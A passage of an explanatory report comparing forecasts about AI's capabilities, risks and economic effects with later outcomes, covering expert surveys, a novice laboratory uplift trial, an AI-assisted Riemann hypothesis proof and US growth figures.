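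| Biosecurity experts: Forecasting Research Institute survey | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | No | Whatever respondents expect, with safeguards specified in one version | Mostly an aid to people making a virus |
| Climate: model by Ye and colleagues | Emissions and warming | 2100 | Yes | Weak carbon price, with a stronger tax for comparison | Uses power, speeds up growth and cuts carbon intensity |

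The biosecurity survey covers only harms, so a biosecurity expert can seem more pessimistic about AI than an economist even if they would agree about everything in the table.

One person could consistently believe both the AI experts' estimate of a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and the economists' forecast that the American economy will be growing by 2.5% a year in 2050. The growth forecast is a median, which a small chance of disaster barely changes. Even if the whole 3% risk fell before 2050, the median would move only from the middle of the outcomes in which humanity survives, ranked by growth, to a point 48.5% of the way up.

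The biosecurity experts' 0.3% covers a single year, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3% chance of extinction. At that rate every year from 2028 to 2100, the chance of at least one epidemic that kills 100,000 people would be about 20%. The experts' figure doesn't conflict with the 3%, because an epidemic of that size would fall far short of extinction.

A single survey can make AI researchers look optimistic or frightened, depending on which result is quoted. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and that 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Almost half of the researchers who thought good outcomes were more likely also gave extremely bad ones at least a 5% chance.

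Changing the horizon can have a similar effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the risk to humanity by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the world's population together with a large fall in wellbeing, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. It isn't clear how much of the narrowing came from the longer period and how much from the broader definition of disaster, but the sceptics evidently saw a risk that AI would cause harm later, or harm of a less final kind.

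### Same words, different answers

The 250-fold gap between the worried group's 25% and the sceptics' 0.1% came from people answering the same question. They had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thought they understood each other's arguments well, so a misreading of the question is unlikely to explain the gap. The organisers had picked them because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about AI researchers or sceptics in general.

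The tournament is better evidence, because its organisers didn't choose people for their opinions of AI. A breakdown that Grace and colleagues quote gives these median forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100, with 95% confidence intervals for the medians:

| Group | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
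| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

Experts on nuclear weapons and disease gave forecasts much closer to the AI experts' than to the superforecasters', so working on AI was not what separated the high forecasts from the low ones. The experts may have shared something else that raised their forecasts, such as an interest in catastrophe or ties to effective altruism. Or people who don't forecast for a living may give higher percentages to unlikely events. In that case, the question's wording would have contributed to the gap even though everyone read the same words, but the groups' agreement on asteroids counts against this explanation.

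People in the same profession also disagree when asked the same question. In all three rounds of the survey of AI researchers, those with first degrees from Asia expected machines to master every task significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America.

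## Forecasts that have been checked against events

Enough forecasts have now come due to begin checking who was right. Nearly all of them cover a few years and modest steps in AI's abilities or use, so they test how well people judge AI's near future but can't yet show who is right about human extinction or 30% economic growth.

### The tournament's first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on these questions. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group from the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

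The overall tie hides differences between subjects. Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by much more. These are the probabilities that each group gave in 2022 to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
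| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of CO₂ from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines removed about 10,000.

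The AI results favour the experts, but by less than they seem to. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so a reader who began with no preference between the two groups should favour the experts by 3.7 to 1 on that result alone. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but this assumes the results are independent. They probably share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models. If they amount to a single surprise, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

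Participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The institute also found that the correlations between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about catastrophe were all close to zero. This is weak evidence about the long run, since someone can be right about the price of hydrogen and still have poor judgement about AI.

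The questions due in 2030 may be more useful for comparing the two groups, depending on how they turn out. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. We would learn almost nothing from humanity's survival to 2030, because both groups were nearly certain of it.

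### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

Experts on biological risk underestimated AI too. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test, years earlier than most respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The institute thought AI had probably reached another of the survey's milestones, which involved long written questions about biological threats.

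An AI model's high test score matters for biological risk mainly if the model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants then had eight weeks in a laboratory to learn three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

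Four people in the AI group completed all three tasks, as did five in the other group. Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict these success rates:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all groups | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. With only 17 virologists and 30 people in each of the other groups, the differences weren't statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time, so the virologists probably do rank last.

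The virologists made the least accurate forecasts of how well novices would do, but they may not have been the least accurate about how much AI would help. Their two medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, compared with 2 times for the superforecasters and 2.25 times for the whole sample. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the laboratory tasks and estimated that AI made completing the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists' ratio is almost identical to that estimate, though the whole sample's also falls just inside the range.

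The trial is much stronger evidence against the forecast success rates than against the forecast benefit from AI. If each novice with AI had a 16% chance of success, the chance that four or fewer out of 77 would succeed would be less than 1%. But so few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues were also far too optimistic about novices, as they planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it.

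AI did help people get started. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. AI helped less with assembling DNA, where the models often made mistakes that beginners couldn't recognise. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to the AI, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

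### How much of the capability reaches the user

Novices gained much more from AI on written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports an experiment with 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems, which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

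Both experiments used some of the same models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better AI can't explain the difference. Part of the explanation may be that people using an AI get less out of it than it is capable of. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* also found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using AI, even on tasks that required no laboratory work. In a laboratory, a novice has to ask the right question, recognise bad answers and carry out the good ones by hand.

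An AI that controlled the equipment itself would avoid much of this loss. The trial can't show what such an AI would do or how hard a real project would be. The researchers supplied the materials and a working laboratory and split the project into separate tasks, so the novices faced fewer obstacles than someone working alone would.

The trial's result only slightly lowered the forecasters' median estimate of epidemic risk. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best lowered their estimate from 0.18% to 0.10%. A small change makes sense if most of the risk comes from skilled groups and accidents. It would also make sense if the forecasters thought the result would soon be out of date, but apparently they didn't. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026,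 and only 11% in 2030, far below the 27% they had originally forecast for 2025.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million since 2000 for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved one by August 2025, when members of the LEAP panel began estimating the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar answers.

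On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day (Faisal (2026), *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*). Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that one of its models had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Harrison Dupré (2026), *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*).

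LEAP's question will nonetheless almost certainly resolve as "no" for 2027. The Clay Institute must first accept the solution, which its rules don't allow until at least two years after publication. It also wants mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it, so a computer's check alone isn't enough, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). A panellist who gave 50% for 2027 because they expected AI to solve a problem in 2026 was right about AI but will score badly. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run LEAP, noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, he told Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

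Because of that rule, LEAP's low numbers overstate how badly its members misjudged AI. A December 2024 survey of AI researchers gives a clearer result. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), which was about 28 years too late.

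LEAP members with low forecasts often pointed out that only one problem had been solved in 25 years. That rate, 4% a year, implies about a 9% chance of another solution by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, nearly the same as the median expert's 10% and 20%. The match may be a coincidence, since panellists also had to allow for AI's progress and the prize rules. But anyone who did extrapolate from that rate was relying on the record of human mathematicians alone. Panellists with high forecasts mostly ignored the historical record or argued that AI had made it irrelevant.

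They also gave weight to a January 2025 claim by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. His forecast was only slightly too early, though other companies succeeded before DeepMind did. In June 2025, 17 months before the Riemann proof, the Clay Institute's president thought AI was still a long way from contributing anything substantial to these problems.

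### The American economy in 2026

Economic forecasts are much harder to score. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists, AI specialists and superforecasters all expected American growth to average 2.5% a year over the five years to 2030. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, near the bottom of its range over the previous two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, November 2026).

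The 4.3% growth rate doesn't show that the forecasters were too cautious. If the economy grew at that rate for a whole year and by 2% in each of the other four, the five-year average would still be just under 2.5%. Some of the recent growth also came from companies' spending on AI infrastructure, which adds to GDP whether or not the AI makes anyone more productive.

The ordinary productivity figure doesn't prove the sceptics right either. Suppose productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.07 points a year, and Aghion and Bunel expect 0.68. Telling the two forecasts apart with reasonable confidence would then take about 11 years of data, even if we knew exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

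Faster growth would show up sooner, but nobody in the survey's middle range expected it by now. Epoch's model and Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario also put their headline growth rates in later years. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. This fits the forecasts of economists who expected slow diffusion, but it also fits forecasts of a sudden acceleration later.

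### Too low on capability, too high on effects?

The results so far suggest that forecasters underestimate AI's capabilities, while their forecasts of its effects are either close to the trend or too high. Todd, a LEAP panellist who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026. AI had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

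A different group of forecasters did better on capability. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, which had recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, typically five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

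| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and slightly too optimistic about software repairs, but they greatly underestimated revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Even if they had started from the true figure and assumed that revenue would triple, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

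Other groups also underestimated how quickly people would use and pay for AI. Todd reports that most of LEAP's forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

Forecasts of how much AI would help with biological weapons erred in both directions. AI Digest's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and similar weapons from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. In the same year, forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. OpenAI was judging what its models could contribute, while the trial measured what people managed to do, so a forecast that "AI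 uplift" would be large or small could have been right by one measure and wrong by the other.

The errors follow a clearer pattern when the questions are sorted by whether success depends on software or on physical work. Forecasts were mostly too low for mathematics, hacking, office use and software revenue. They were too high for novices' laboratory work, hydrogen and carbon capture. Many economists also had physical work in mind when they predicted that AI would spread slowly. But it's easy to find a rule that fits a dozen results after seeing them, and the climate technologies have little to do with AI. Software repairs and public concern about technology don't fit the rule.

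### Who to trust on what

The record gives only patchy support to the idea that AI researchers are the best judges of what AI can do. AI experts beat superforecasters on AI in the tournament. But AI researchers as a whole expected a major mathematical result decades later than it came, and LEAP's computer scientists did not stand out from its economists on the same subject.

AI Digest's respondents were unusually accurate on benchmarks. Expecting human-level AI soon does not explain their accuracy, since those who expected it after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it earlier, though the difference could be chance. They may have been accurate because they followed the benchmarks closely. Todd argues that the leaders of AI companies have been the best guides, because most of what they said would happen within six months took six to 18 months. But Todd had written in early 2025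 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and so had a reason to look favourably on similar forecasts. Todd's tally also covers 18 months in which progress sped up, which would make any optimist's forecasts look better.

Domain experts have no better record of forecasting effects. Virologists were the furthest off in predicting how novices would perform in a laboratory, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The tournament's domain experts were further off than superforecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture. Economists have not had a fair test, because they and the AI specialists gave the same median growth forecast for 2030.

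Superforecasters were themselves the domain experts on one question, when AI would beat a benchmark of their accuracy, and their forecast was the least wrong. Their median forecast was 2028, while other experts said 2030 and the public said 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Several models were already statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

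Combining forecasts has improved accuracy more than choosing one profession's forecasts over another's. In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But combining forecasts doesn't correct an error that all the forecasters share. Any average of the two groups' forecasts for the mathematical olympiad would have given AI less than a 9% chance of the gold-medal score it achieved.
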